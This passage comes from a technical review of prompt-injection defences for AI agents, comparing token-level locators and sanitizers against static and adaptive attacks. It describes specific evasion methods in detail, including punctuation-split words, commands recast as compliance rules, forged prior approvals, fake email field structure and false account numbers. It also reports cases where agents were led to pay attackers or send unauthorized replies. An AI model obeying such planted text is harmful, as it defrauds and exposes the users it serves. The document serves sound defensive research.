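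CausalArmor divides each piece's influence Δ, the drop in log probability, by the number of tokens in the action, |*Y*|, so that scores for long and short actions are comparable. It flags a tool result *S* if

Δ_S / |*Y*| > Δ_U / |*Y*| − τ

where *U* is the user's request. The margin τ is zero by default, and a higher value flags more results. Here are two hypothetical actions of 20 tokens each, with the supplier's email as the tool result:

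| | Forward the inbox summary to an outsider | Send the order details to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clerk ask for this? | No | Yes |
| Log probability with the full input | −4 | −4 |
| Without the clerk's request | −6 | −44 |
| Without the email | −44 | −14 |
| Influence of the request, per token | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Influence of the email, per token | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Does CausalArmor flag the email? | Yes | No |

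CausalArmor uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite a tool result after flagging it. Gemini receives the user's request and the name of the proposed tool, and must remove instructions while keeping relevant facts. The influence test only selects the tool result, so the choice of which words to remove is left to Gemini.

CausalArmor also substitutes a placeholder for the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the first flagged result. In one test, an agent read a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker had added a claim that the file was only a preview and that the agent had to make a payment to see the rest. The agent accepted this claim in its reasoning and made the payment even though the sanitizer had removed the claim from the notice. When CausalArmor also replaced the reasoning, the agent looked up the scheduled rent payment instead. Across all tests, replacing the reasoning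 reduced average attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%.

The agent then proposes a new action based on the cleaned input. In the published algorithm, this action runs without a second check.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three attack templates. The table compares it with PromptArmor, which uses a generative filter on every tool output. Times are relative to the undefended agent, and attack success is the highest rate among the three templates.

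| Agent | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Time without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 54% | 1.00 | 32% |
| | PromptArmor | 41% | 2.44 | 0.6% |
| | CausalArmor | 56% | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89% | 1.00 | 19% |
| | PromptArmor | 74% | 2.20 | 0.0% |
| | CausalArmor | 82% | 1.27 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 93% | 1.00 | 8.9% |
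| | PromptArmor | 77% | 1.78 | 0.3% |
| | CausalArmor | 87% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

CausalArmor was about as secure as PromptArmor but faster, and agents using it completed more tasks. It still lowered the two stronger agents' task completion by six or seven percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, agents using it took 1.4 to 2.0 times as long as undefended agents.

On DoomArena, a harder benchmark, the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and changes a shop's product database in response. CausalArmor cut attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%, while task completion without an attack fell from 74% to 71%.

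CausalArmor removes one tool result at a time, so duplicates could weaken its signal. If two results contain the same forwarding request, removing either one changes little because the other remains. The comparison could still flag them, since the user's request also has little influence on the forwarding action, but the result would depend on small differences between numbers near zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence across several pieces, and suggest testing groups of pieces with methods similar to Shapley values. They expect such attacks to be difficult because a successful injection usually needs one decisive passage that tells the agent to act.

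### When the user needs information from a tool

Comparing the influence of retrieved text with that of the user's request partly solves the problem that useful text also affects actions. CausalArmor doesn't flag a fact in an email as long as the request has more influence on the action. But users often leave important details for the agent to find, and then a harmless fact may have more influence than the request.

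*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. If the request includes Alice's account number, the request strongly influences the transfer. If the agent has to look up the number with a banking tool, some of that influence shifts to the tool result. The user has authorized the same transfer in both cases.

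To measure this effect, Ahad and colleagues built 24 sets of matched cases. They kept the action the same and changed only whether a required value came from the user or a legitimate tool. They also included unauthorized versions, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. CausalArmor's code wasn't available, so they reconstructed its score from the published description and computed it with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

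Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 sets, with both models. The unauthorized actions did look worse on average than the authorized ones that relied on a tool, but that difference was only about half as large as the effect of moving the value. No threshold separated the two kinds of action well:

| Model used for scoring | Threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
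|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CausalArmor's default | 62.5% | 75% |
| Llama | Strict enough to avoid false flags | 0% | 25% |
| Gemma | CausalArmor's default | 73% | 92% |
| Gemma | Strict enough to avoid false flags | 0% | 37.5% |

These rates don't measure how often false flags occur in normal use, because Ahad and colleagues designed the cases to expose the problem and chose the actions in advance. However, they found a similar pattern in 29 privileged decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of decisions where it contained the required value, but in only 17% of those where the agent had to get the value from a tool.

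A false flag does limited harm in CausalArmor because it leads to a rewrite, and the sanitizer should keep Alice's account number. This may be why CausalArmor completed most AgentDojo tasks despite the weakness. The comparison is useful for deciding when to inspect a tool result more closely, but it doesn't prove that the result contains an injection.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate information from control more directly. It reruns the agent on versions of the tool outputs that keep the facts but weaken any commands. If the agent no longer proposes a similar action, AttriGuard blocks the original one. Alice's account number would still be in the weakened text, so AttriGuard should allow the transfer to her but block a transfer that depended on a planted command. None of the standard attacks succeeded in tests on four models and two benchmarks. Task completion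 without an attack fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled.

When Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on their matched cases, it blocked 47% of the authorized actions and 36% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in complete runs on 14 other tasks. When a tool output contained text that conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced the share of runs with the unauthorized outcome from 24% to 3%.

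AttriGuard evaluates actions and doesn't mark injected text, but it still has to solve much of the same problem as a locator, because it must weaken commands without losing facts. He et al. exclude cases where the user gives a document full authority over an action, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker then only has to add an item to the list.

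## Attacks designed against the locator

Most of the success rates so far come from static attacks, which people wrote without regard to the locator being tested. They test whether a locator finds injections that already circulate. Adaptive tests are needed to measure how it performs against an attacker who studies it, writes an injection to get past it, and tries again after a failure.

### What the attacker may know

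He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, separate the two kinds of attacker by feedback. Their static attacker finishes the injection before the agent starts its task and never queries the system. Their adaptive attacker plants an injection, watches what the agent does, and revises the text. In tests of locators, attackers often know more than this:

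| What the attacker knows | What this allows | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| The application's responses | Rewording until an injection works | Anyone who can use the same assistant |
| The marked spans | Seeing which words to change | Users of a product that displays its deletions |
| The code | Targeting a particular step of the method | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| The weights | Calculating which changes reduce the marks | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |

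Anyone with the locator's code and weights can run their own copy and see which tokens it marks. The attacker who wrote the supplier's delivery note can't see the clerk's screen, but could test drafts on a copy of the same assistant before sending one. This would be easy with PISanitizer, because its code is public and its surrogate is an open model.

PromptLocate's oracle prompts its model to repeat a random key, which the defender can keep secret even when everything else is public. An attacker with the model's weights therefore still has to find wording that works for most keys.

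### Two conditions at once

Let *x* be the host text, *a* the attacker's text, *s* the user's request and *f* the backend model. If *R* stands for deleting the marked tokens, the attacker wants

*f*(*s* ⊕ *R*(*x* ⊕ *a*)) ≃ *y*

where *y* is the attacker's desired response and ≃ means that the two have the same meaning. The most direct way to achieve this is to find text that the backend obeys and the locator leaves unmarked. The attacker can also succeed if the locator marks part of *a* but leaves a working command.

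If a search finds no injected command that evades the locator and still affects the model, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. Running the same attacks on an unprotected model helps to interpret the result. If they barely affect that model, their failure against the locator is weak evidence that the locator works. But if every rewording that hides a command from the locator also weakens the command, the locator has a real advantage. Developers' tests of their own locators often don't rule out either explanation.

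### Eight attacks on PromptLocate

Jia and colleagues tested eight attacks on PromptLocate, each aimed at one of its three steps: cutting the document into segments, finding the instruction and finding the injected data. All eight start from the combined attack. The table shows how well PromptLocate located each injection and the model's average score on the attacker's task before and after removal of the located text:

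| Property the attack exploits | ROUGE-L | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static combined attack) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| An injection can be anywhere in the document | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| A document can contain two injections | 0.94 | 0.20 and 0.37 | 0.08 and 0.03 |
| Very short segments reveal little | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| One segment can mix injected and host text | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
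| An optimized separator can mislead the oracle | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| An optimized separator and instruction can mislead the oracle | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Injected data can come before its instruction | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Host text can be mixed into the injected data | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The scores after removal are close to what the model's ordinary mistakes would produce anyway. But two of the attacks scored only 0.14 before removal, so PromptLocate had little to prevent.

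Position explains part of this weakness. The score for the combined attack falls from 0.50 to 0.29 when the attack moves from the end of the document to a random position. The attack that mixes injected and host text in one segment also uses random positions. Its score is 0.14, about half of 0.29, which suggests that hiding the boundaries caused the further drop.

The two attacks on the oracle also suggest that evading the locator makes an attack less effective. Letting the search change the instruction as well as the separator made the injection harder to locate, reducing ROUGE-L from 0.96 to 0.91, but it also reduced the attack's score from 0.24 to 0.14. A better search might have found text that was both well hidden and effective.

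The attacks that targeted PromptLocate's search for injected data remained more effective than the others and hurt localization the most. They still failed once the text it located was removed, presumably because PromptLocate usually found the injected instruction, and the injected data does little without it.

None of the eight attacks targets more than one step. Jia and colleagues also assume that a detector has already flagged the document, and they acknowledge that an attack that gets past the detector also gets past PromptLocate. The attacks therefore don't try to evade the detector, which would be the most direct way to evade PromptLocate.

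### Six attacks on PISanitizer

Geng and colleagues tested six adaptive attacks on questions from HotpotQA, with Llama-3.1-8B as both the surrogate and the backend. The table shows attack success rates:

| Property the attack exploits | No defence | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| A single surviving copy of an injection is enough | 82% | 4% |
| The surrogate may obey a command to do nothing | 40% | 3% |
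| The surrogate and the backend receive different requests | 39% | 0% |
| Widely spaced peaks of attention don't merge | 35% | 3% |
| Gradient search may find a strong injection that draws little attention | 62% | 0% |
| Gradient search may find an injection that draws little attention, regardless of strength | 62% | 4% |

According to Geng and colleagues, telling the surrogate to do nothing fails because that is also a command and draws attention when the surrogate obeys it. A command that depends on the user's request could in principle go unmarked, but the handwritten version never succeeded.

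Three of the handwritten attacks were fairly weak to begin with, at 35% to 40%, while the static combined attack reached 66% on the same questions. The attack that repeats the injection was strong, but it used only three copies, and PISanitizer can make up to five passes over a document.

The search for an injection that was both strong and inconspicuous reached 62% without a defence, while ordinary gradient search, which ignores the locator, reached 96%. Geng and colleagues say the two goals conflicted, which fits their argument that an effective injection is bound to attract attention. However, the search used the same separator as the combined attack, which had reached 66% with no search. So the optimizer added no strength to the text it started from and may simply have got stuck.

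### Automated attacks on Rennervate

The adaptive attacks on Rennervate were strong without a defence, so their failure against it is more informative. Zhong and colleagues used two programs, PAIR and TAP, in which one language model writes an injection, another judges the application's response, and the first revises the injection. PAIR could make up to 20 attempts and TAP up to 70. Without a defence, each program succeeded in at least 94% of 100 cases on every backend.

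With Rennervate, PAIR and TAP succeeded in at most 2% of cases on four of the five backends. On the fifth, LLaMA3, PAIR succeeded in 19% and TAP in 9%. TAP had the larger budget, so its lower rate may be due to chance. Rennervate also missed 35% of the injections on LLaMA3 in one static test.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a gradient search that used Rennervate's weights to look for injections that the classifier would label clean. They ran it on five datasets with LLaMA2. The attack success rate was 93% to 99.5% without a defence and 0% to 5% with Rennervate.

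The ordinary version of this search, which did not include the goal of evading Rennervate, had succeeded 0% to 7% of the time on the same five datasets. The average rates were 2.4% with the evasion goal and 2.2% without it, so access to the locator's weights barely helped the search. Rennervate may be hard to evade, or the search may have made poor use of the weights. The test also used LLaMA2, on which PAIR and TAP never succeeded. LLaMA3, on which they did best, would have been a harder test for Rennervate.

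### People against CommandSans

Human attackers can invent methods that a search program wouldn't try. In Das and colleagues' study of CommandSans, expert attackers had the source code and a full description of the email agent, but not the tagger's weights. After each submission, they saw a score, a record of the agent's actions and the parts of their email that CommandSans had deleted. They could also turn the defence off to check whether an attack worked without it.

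Without a defence, 34.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 2.8% with CommandSans. These percentages correspond to 122 and 10 successes out of 355, so the researchers probably ran the same emails with and without the defence. If so, the 34.4% includes emails that people had already distorted to get past the tagger. They might have done better against an agent they knew to be unprotected.

The attackers found only two methods that worked. One was to break up important words with punctuation. A large backend model can still interpret such words, but a small encoder processes them as unfamiliar fragments. This gap in ability could grow as backend models improve. The other method, which worked in a single submission, was to present the demand as a rule instead of a command.

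Attacks succeeded six times out of 355 (1.7%) against the starred version of CommandSans, but this is not an adaptive result. Das and colleagues trained that version after the study and tested it on the old emails, so nobody had a chance to look for its weaknesses. They trained it partly to stop the word-splitting attacks, and they report that it stops every one that had worked before but still lets the reworded demand through. The other five successes are unexplained, though some may be emails that the first version had caught.

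### PISanitizer under a stronger attack

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) put PISanitizer through a much harder test, with very different results. It compared eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, including question answering, summarization and code completion. All five authors had also worked on PISanitizer, so the test isn't independent, but they had no obvious reason to make their own method look bad.

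Their adaptive attack uses a language model to rewrite an injection as a plausible part of the document, with ten kinds of framing. If no version works, the model revises the text according to whether the defence seems to have removed it or the backend seems to have ignored it. The attacker needs only the application's responses. The table shows average success rates for some of the defences:

| Defence | Combined attack | Plain instruction | Adaptive attack |
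|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 26% | 45% |

PISanitizer did best of these four against both static attacks but stopped few adaptive ones. The adaptive attack's success rate against it ranged from 54% on passage retrieval to 100% on two sets of long summarization tasks.

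Several differences could explain why this rate is so much higher than the 0% to 4% in the earlier test. The attacker could try many versions of an injection and needed only one to succeed, whereas the 2.8% for CommandSans is the success rate per submission. The attacker's goals also differed, and included phishing links, advertisements and false notices of system failures, which a language model had written to fit each document. A false notice can mislead a reader without giving any command, so PISanitizer may have had less to find.

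In the earlier adaptive tests, one model served as both backend and surrogate. Here the backend was Qwen3-4B, while PISanitizer's default surrogate is Llama-3.1-8B, so an injection might have steered the backend without having the same effect on the surrogate.

Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the claim that an attacker must choose between strength and stealth. The adaptive attack was the most effective one on an unprotected model, and PISanitizer stopped it least often.

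Attacks that a program revised using feedback also succeeded far more often against PromptArmor in *PIArena* (92%) than in its developers' tests (0.3%). The tasks differ, and the filtering models may too, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. But developers' own adaptive tests have been a poor guide to how these two defences perform elsewhere.

Results against static attacks don't always carry over from one benchmark to another. Geng and colleagues found that PISanitizer reduced the success rate of a static attack on AgentDojo from 42% to 7%. On single pages from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, the rate was 37% without a defence and 38% with PISanitizer.

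### The gap between static and adaptive success

In June 2026, He and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare the strongest static attack with the strongest adaptive attack against each of seven other defences. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The difference was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

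This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adaptation. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so those ran on 40 cases that the researchers call a "vulnerable subset". Vulnerable cases should produce higher success rates even if the attacks don't adapt. Taking the highest of six results from only 40 cases also favours attacks that did well by chance.

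He and colleagues' explanation for the gap is more useful for judging locators than its exact size. They argue that the seven defences respond to how the retrieved text looks or to the behaviour it causes, without checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change the features a defence examines. He and colleagues credit Nasr and colleagues (2025) with showing that adaptive attacks can invalidate the results of static tests, and used that team's settings for one of their own attacks. *PISmith* (March 2026) also found that leading defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

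None of the seven defences marks individual tokens, and *PIArena* included only one token-level locator, PISanitizer. The evidence therefore applies to other locators to different degrees.

PromptLocate's oracle is a retrained version of DataSentinel, which both studies tested. On the four *PIArena* sets with short documents from the SQuAD and Dolly datasets, adding DataSentinel lowered the model's task scores by at most 0.01 when there was no attack. However, the adaptive attack succeeded against it 78% to 84% of the time. PromptLocate also works best on short documents. Retraining changed the oracle somewhat, but many injections that got past DataSentinel would probably get past PromptLocate too.

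CommandSans also receives only the document, not the user's request, so the argument about changing the wording applies to it. One attacker in the red-team study succeeded by changing the wording. It is unknown how often a program that kept trying would succeed.

The evidence against Rennervate is weaker, because it withstood two programs that also revise injections using the application's responses. But the injections in that test asked simple quiz questions, which are hard to disguise as part of an unrelated document, whereas the *PIArena* injections were relevant to the text around them. That test also used older backend models.

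### Can a fixed locator hold?

There is a strong argument that any fixed locator will eventually fail. An attacker can choose from a vast number of texts, and the locator will be wrong about some of them. The attacker needs only one such text that the backend also obeys. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of meeting both conditions, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

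1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* = 2.8%, the rate in the CommandSans study, the chance of at least one success is about 51% after 25 independent attempts and 94% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can use feedback to improve later attempts, and one who keeps repeating the same idea may never succeed. But persistence helps as long as *q* is above zero. Once an injection works, the attacker can send it to everyone who uses the same locator.

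On this view, the attack success rate should rise with the number of attempts until it approaches the rate with no defence, and retraining on known attacks should leave the locator vulnerable to new ones. The 86% success rate against PISanitizer, compared with 99% with no defence, fits the first prediction.

Others can reply that a locator is useful if it makes attacks harder. At the rates in the CommandSans study, an attacker needs about three submissions per success without a defence and about 35 with one. Many attackers can't make that many informed attempts. Someone who plants a command on a public webpage may never learn whether an assistant read it, and most injections found on the web come from a few dozen templates, which suggests that the attackers aren't adapting them.

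On this view, success should stay low for attackers who have few attempts or no feedback, even if a determined expert can get through. The static results and the CommandSans study support this. DataFilter and DataSentinel also blocked a substantial share of the adaptive attacks in *PIArena*, although DataSentinel did so partly by flagging clean documents.

The two views are compatible because their predictions are about different attackers. A curve of success rate against the number of attempts would show how much effort a locator adds to an attack, which a single success rate can't. It would also make it easier to compare tests that allow different numbers of attempts.

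The benefit also depends on whether the defender keeps the locator fixed. Das and colleagues blocked the word-splitting method by retraining. After He and colleagues trained an agent on a deliberately varied set of generated attacks, none of their six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. Their method doesn't locate injections, but a developer could similarly train a tagger on varied attacks.

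To retrain the locator, the defender has to learn about new attacks. When an attacker experiments on the clerk's real inbox, an investigator can study the failed injections, many of which the locator will have marked, before one succeeds. The defender has no failed attempts to study if the attacker practises on a private copy of the locator.

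## Injections that contain no instruction

Suppose the clerk's assistant reads two emails with the same text: "Our bank details have changed. The account for this invoice is now 4471 0092." In one case the supplier has changed banks, and in the other an attacker wrote the text and owns the account. A program that reads only the text gets the same input both times, so it can't tell the false account number from the true one. If it marks the number with probability *p*, it misses the false one with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly marks the true one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

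Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove the same result for an agent deciding whether to act. Their theorem applies when the agent can't distinguish a situation where an action is appropriate from one where an attacker has made it look appropriate. They don't prove that every application has such a pair of situations, since that depends on what the agent can verify.

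### A limit on text-only classifiers

Most false notices aren't exact copies of true ones, so the practical question is how much the two kinds of text overlap. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of text *x* among injected passages and *Q*(*x*) its probability among legitimate ones. The total variation distance is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max_A |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where *A* can be any set of texts. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

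A text-only classifier in effect chooses a set *A* of texts to mark. Its true positive rate is *P*(*A*) and its false positive rate is *Q*(*A*), so

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

Marking some texts at random doesn't help, because the result is an average over several such sets. If the distance is 0.1, a classifier that marks 1% of legitimate passages can catch at most 11% of injected ones.

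A classifier can reach this limit. Suppose 10% of injected notices contain wording that no supplier uses, 10% of legitimate notices contain wording that no attacker uses, and the remaining 90% of each kind follow the same pattern. The classifier can catch the first 10% with no false alarms. To catch more, it must flag notices that both sides write, and each extra percentage point of injections caught adds a percentage point of false alarms. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses a similar construction to show that no tighter limit holds in general.

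The limit can be stricter when every sender needs protection from false alarms. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies the inequality to detectors of AI-written essays, where some students naturally write like a machine. Some honest suppliers may also write like fraudsters. If the closest supplier's notices are at a distance of 0.05 from the injections, and the classifier may mark at most 1% of that supplier's notices, it can catch at most 6% of injections.

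Showing that the distance is large is easier than showing that it is small. Garland explains that if a classifier is right 80% of the time on equal numbers of both kinds, the distance is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The distance could still be large when a classifier does no better than chance, because a better one might succeed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. One version claims authority, for example by saying that company policy has already cleared the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. The other says that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored a random email claiming authority as more suspicious than a random neutral one 43% and 59% of the time, respectively, close to the 50% expected by chance.

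A classifier trained to recognize claims of prior approval could probably separate these emails easily, so the result doesn't show that their distance is small. But every such claim in the test counts as an attack, while in a real office some are true. A classifier that learned to mark them all would do well on the test but would also delete genuine approvals.

### Commands written as facts or rules

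An attacker can reword a command as a statement. The delivery note could say that the supplier's audit rules require every buyer's inbox summary to go to a certain address, instead of telling the assistant to forward it there. One expert attacker got past CommandSans by presenting commands as third-party compliance rules. Das and colleagues point out that this was one submission out of 360, and conclude that attackers are much more constrained if they avoid explicit instructions. However, some of the 360 submissions used other methods, so the figure isn't the success rate of this rewording.

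*PARSE* (June 2026) tests injections written in the language a profession uses to convey authority. Its benchmark has 122 tasks based on real documents of at most 500 words each, cut from sources that include company filings, federal rules, medical abstracts, scientific papers and reports on software failures. For each document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a legitimate task, a malicious goal and an injection that expresses the goal in the document's own vocabulary. No person checked these. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5.

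The defence, also called PARSE, rewrites documents. It first scores how directive each document is and paraphrases those that score below 0.5. For the others, a model estimates how likely each sentence is to have been injected, given the document's field, and lists the document's facts. A second model neutralizes the most suspicious sentences, lightly rewrites the doubtful ones and keeps the rest. The program then checks that every listed fact is still there and tries once more if any are missing.

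| Defence | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Markers around the retrieved text | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Repeating the agent's instructions after the document | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing every document | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a classifier of harmful content | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

With PARSE, 19 attacks succeeded, compared with 31 with no defence and 23 with simple markers. The improvement over no defence has a *p*-value of 0.014, which is above the threshold of about 0.007 after correcting for seven comparisons. The evidence that PARSE works is therefore suggestive, and only four fewer attacks succeeded with it than with markers.

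The injections also did not blend in completely with the surrounding text. In the 84 documents with usable records, 42% of the injected sentences scored at least 0.6 for suspicion, while none of the 104 legitimate sentences with words such as "shall" or "must" did. Nobody had revised the injections to lower their scores.

An attacker who knew the method could exploit its protection of facts. If the program lists the new account number as a fact, the rewriting model has to keep it. *PARSE* acknowledges this weakness but doesn't test it. *PARSE* also questions how CommandSans would handle legitimate authority language, but that concern is untested, as is the tagger's performance on the camouflaged injections.

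### When the attacker's task matches the user's

An attacker needs no command if the user has already asked the model to do something useful to the attacker. When the user asks a question and the model answers it from retrieved passages, a false passage can produce a false answer. Geng and colleagues tested this in *PIArena* with questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table compares the success of planted false information with that of the combined attack, which uses explicit commands, on the same dataset:

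| Defence | Combined attack | False information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 5% | 67% |
| DataFilter | 33% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 62% | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 23% | 44% |

PISanitizer's results changed the most, from stopping nearly all of the attacks that contained instructions to stopping few of those that didn't, as expected of a method that looks for text the surrogate obeys. Attention Tracker held the success rate of false-information attacks to 1%, but it also reduced the score for answering ordinary questions to zero.

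DataSentinel blocked almost half of the false-information attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also lowered the score on clean questions from 0.91 to 0.80, which suggests that it flagged about an eighth of them. If these rough rates are right, the distance between the planted and ordinary text was at least 0.3. The false passages were therefore detectably different from ordinary text, even though they needed no command. An attacker could presumably reduce that distance by revising the passages to read more like the surrounding text.

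An attacker can also format false information to look like part of the tool output's structure. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose body contains punctuation and field names that imitate the start of a second email, with someone else's name as the sender. The email program treats all of this as body text, but the model may process it as two emails and continue the user's task with a false record of who wrote what.

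Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. Without an extra defence, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 ordinary injections. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 35% of the ordinary injections and none of the 108 new attacks. The imitation punctuation is detectable in the text, and in a separate test a filter that removed such characters stopped nearly all attacks on one common data format. But the filter also removed them from web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

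### Injection or false information?

Researchers disagree about whether text without an instruction counts as an injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as instructions that influence an agent even though their source has no authority to direct it. Under that definition, a false account number does not count as an injection because it is only false information. OpenAI's explainer for users applies the term more broadly, to an email whose misinformation leads an agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Choi and colleagues also classify their attacks as indirect prompt injection.

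Whether planted text without an instruction counts as an injection affects how to score a locator. If the answer key marks only instructions to an AI, a locator can get a perfect score while missing text that leads a clerk to send a payment to a thief. Such a key is reasonable for testing a command tagger, but its results shouldn't be reported as protection against everything an attacker might plant.

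The type of false claim also affects who should deal with it. A false account number could deceive the clerk as easily as the assistant, and companies already have procedures for this kind of fraud, such as calling the supplier. But if a document falsely claims that the clerk has authorized automatic replies, only the assistant is likely to believe it, and the clerk can immediately say it is false. Calling both claims "misinformation" would hide this difference.

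### Are these attacks rare and limited?

Defenders can reply that an attacker who gives no instruction has less control. The false account number is useful only if the agent is going to pay the invoice, and it won't make an assistant that is summarizing a message forward the whole inbox. The single success in the CommandSans study supports this view, as do the injections found on the open web. Nearly all of those are explicit commands, although the search phrases were bound to turn up more of that kind.

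Yet false claims can extend what an agent is willing to do. In a second experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The user had authorized only reading tasks, and the attacker tried to make the assistant send a reply anyway. The attacker's instructions banned direct commands to the assistant. It could revise each email using feedback, with up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts.

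The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 cases, compared with under 1% for the original emails. The most common method was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to approve automatic replies. The assistant treated the forgery as the user's own words. The best emails worked 63% of the time when the researchers reused them on GPT-5.4 and 93% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

The result partly reflects the assistant's setup, since it had instructions to send emails without asking whenever that seemed appropriate. Any reply also counted as a success, even a routine acknowledgement, which does less harm than leaking an inbox. Still, the gap between the original and revised emails suggests that a static test with few successes is weak evidence that such attacks are hard.

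OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time. It included a false claim that the assistant had full authorization to process employee records, but also an instruction about where to submit them. Attacks like this mix false claims with instructions, so a locator might still find part of the text.

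### What a locator can use besides the text

The limit applies to whatever information the classifier receives. If it also receives extra information *e*, the relevant distance is between the distributions of the pairs (*x*, *e*). This distance can't be smaller than the distance between the distributions of the texts alone, and it is larger if *e* helps to separate texts that look the same.

Suppose a mail system reports whether each notice came from the supplier's verified account, and that 95% of true notices and 5% of false ones did. A program that marks every unverified notice catches 95% of the false ones and wrongly marks 5% of the true ones, even if all the notices are worded identically.

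A locator can therefore avoid the limit by using information about who wrote each passage. In the supplier's email, the order system could label the delivery note as text from an outsider, and a locator could mark any account number in it. The label has to come from the software, because an attacker can forge a name or a quoted message in the text. The label doesn't prove that the passage is true, since messages from a thief who takes over the supplier's mail account would get the supplier's label.

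Tracking such labels can make agents complete fewer tasks. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL, a system that records where data came from and restricts how the agent can use it. Its strictest version stopped all 108 attacks, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. In the less strict version, 23% of attacks succeeded because a programming error dropped the labels when a model extracted values from a tool output. Another method adds random characters to the names of data fields so that attackers can't easily imitate them. Agents using it completed 83% of tasks, but 29% of attacks still succeeded, typically by adding a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole.

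The user's request can also help identify an injection. A sentence inviting the assistant to reply is harmless if the clerk asked it to answer routine mail, but suspicious if the clerk asked only for a summary. The request doesn't help when the true and false text fit it equally well, as when the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice. AlignmentCheck, a program that compares an agent's behaviour with the user's request, allowed 94 of Choi and colleagues' 108 attacks. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but gave the right reason for only one.

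Using the request also depends on users being clear about what they want. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models a user's general permission to handle certain requests, then sent requests outside that permission. The models carried out 30% to 36% of them. After seeing up to ten examples of legitimate requests, they carried out 7% to 25%. Those examples take time to collect, and an attacker who can influence the early ones could make later requests seem normal.

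The action an agent is about to take adds limited information, because the agent's model works it out from the text and the user's request. If these are the same for a true and a false notice, the proposed payments will follow the same pattern, and a causal test would find the account number equally influential in both cases. To tell the notices apart, a program has to compare the action with something the attacker doesn't control, such as the account number the company already has on file. Even then, a genuine change of bank will look wrong until someone confirms it. SPILLWAY avoids this check by deleting claims about changed accounts, whether they are true or false.

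The action still helps decide when an outside check is worth the delay and someone's time. A company can't verify every sentence in every email, but it could call the supplier, on a number it already has, before the first payment to a new account. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also suggest asking the user or using cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, but note that each method can verify only some claims.

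OpenAI argues that spotting such attacks is as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate safeguard is meant to block it or show the user what would be sent and ask for approval.

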